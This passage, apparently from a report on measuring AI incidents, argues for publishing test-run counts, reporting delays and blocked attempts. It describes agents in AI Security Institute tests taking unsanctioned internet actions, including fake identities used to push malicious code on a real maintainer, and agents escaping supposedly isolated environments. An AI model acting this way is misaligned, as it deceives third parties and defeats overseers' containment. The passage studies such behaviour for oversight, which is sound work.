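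After an accident in its own testing, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported the number of test runs, which lets readers calculate a rate. The institute said that its agents, which ran on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July, during a set of 122 runs, as Willison (2026) noted on 5 August. The actions included creating fake identities to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, the actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, or 8 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 4.5 to 14 percent. This rate shouldn't be applied to ordinary use, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and its instructions wrongly led the agents to believe that the task had no solution.

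Companies should also publish their delays beside the count and list each incident under the date it happened. Anthropic's total for January 2026 was zero in July and one by September. If the company had filed the fourth incident under September, its agents would have seemed to get worse just as it was fixing the problem. Listing incidents by the date they happened also means old totals keep growing, and readers could use past growth to judge how much the latest total is likely to rise.

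The same table should include blocked attempts. Bouke splits the chance that an agent exceeds its limits into the chance that it tries and the chance that its environment lets it succeed. In one study he cites, a model attempted forbidden actions in 82 percent of runs and succeeded in 41 percent. In another, a model tried in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. The second model's 12 percent success rate makes it look much safer, but it tried more often and its restrictions blocked most of its attempts. In 19 of the 22 incidents in Bouke's audit, agents got out through an open internet connection from an environment that should have been isolated, and none of the reports said how many attempts had failed first.
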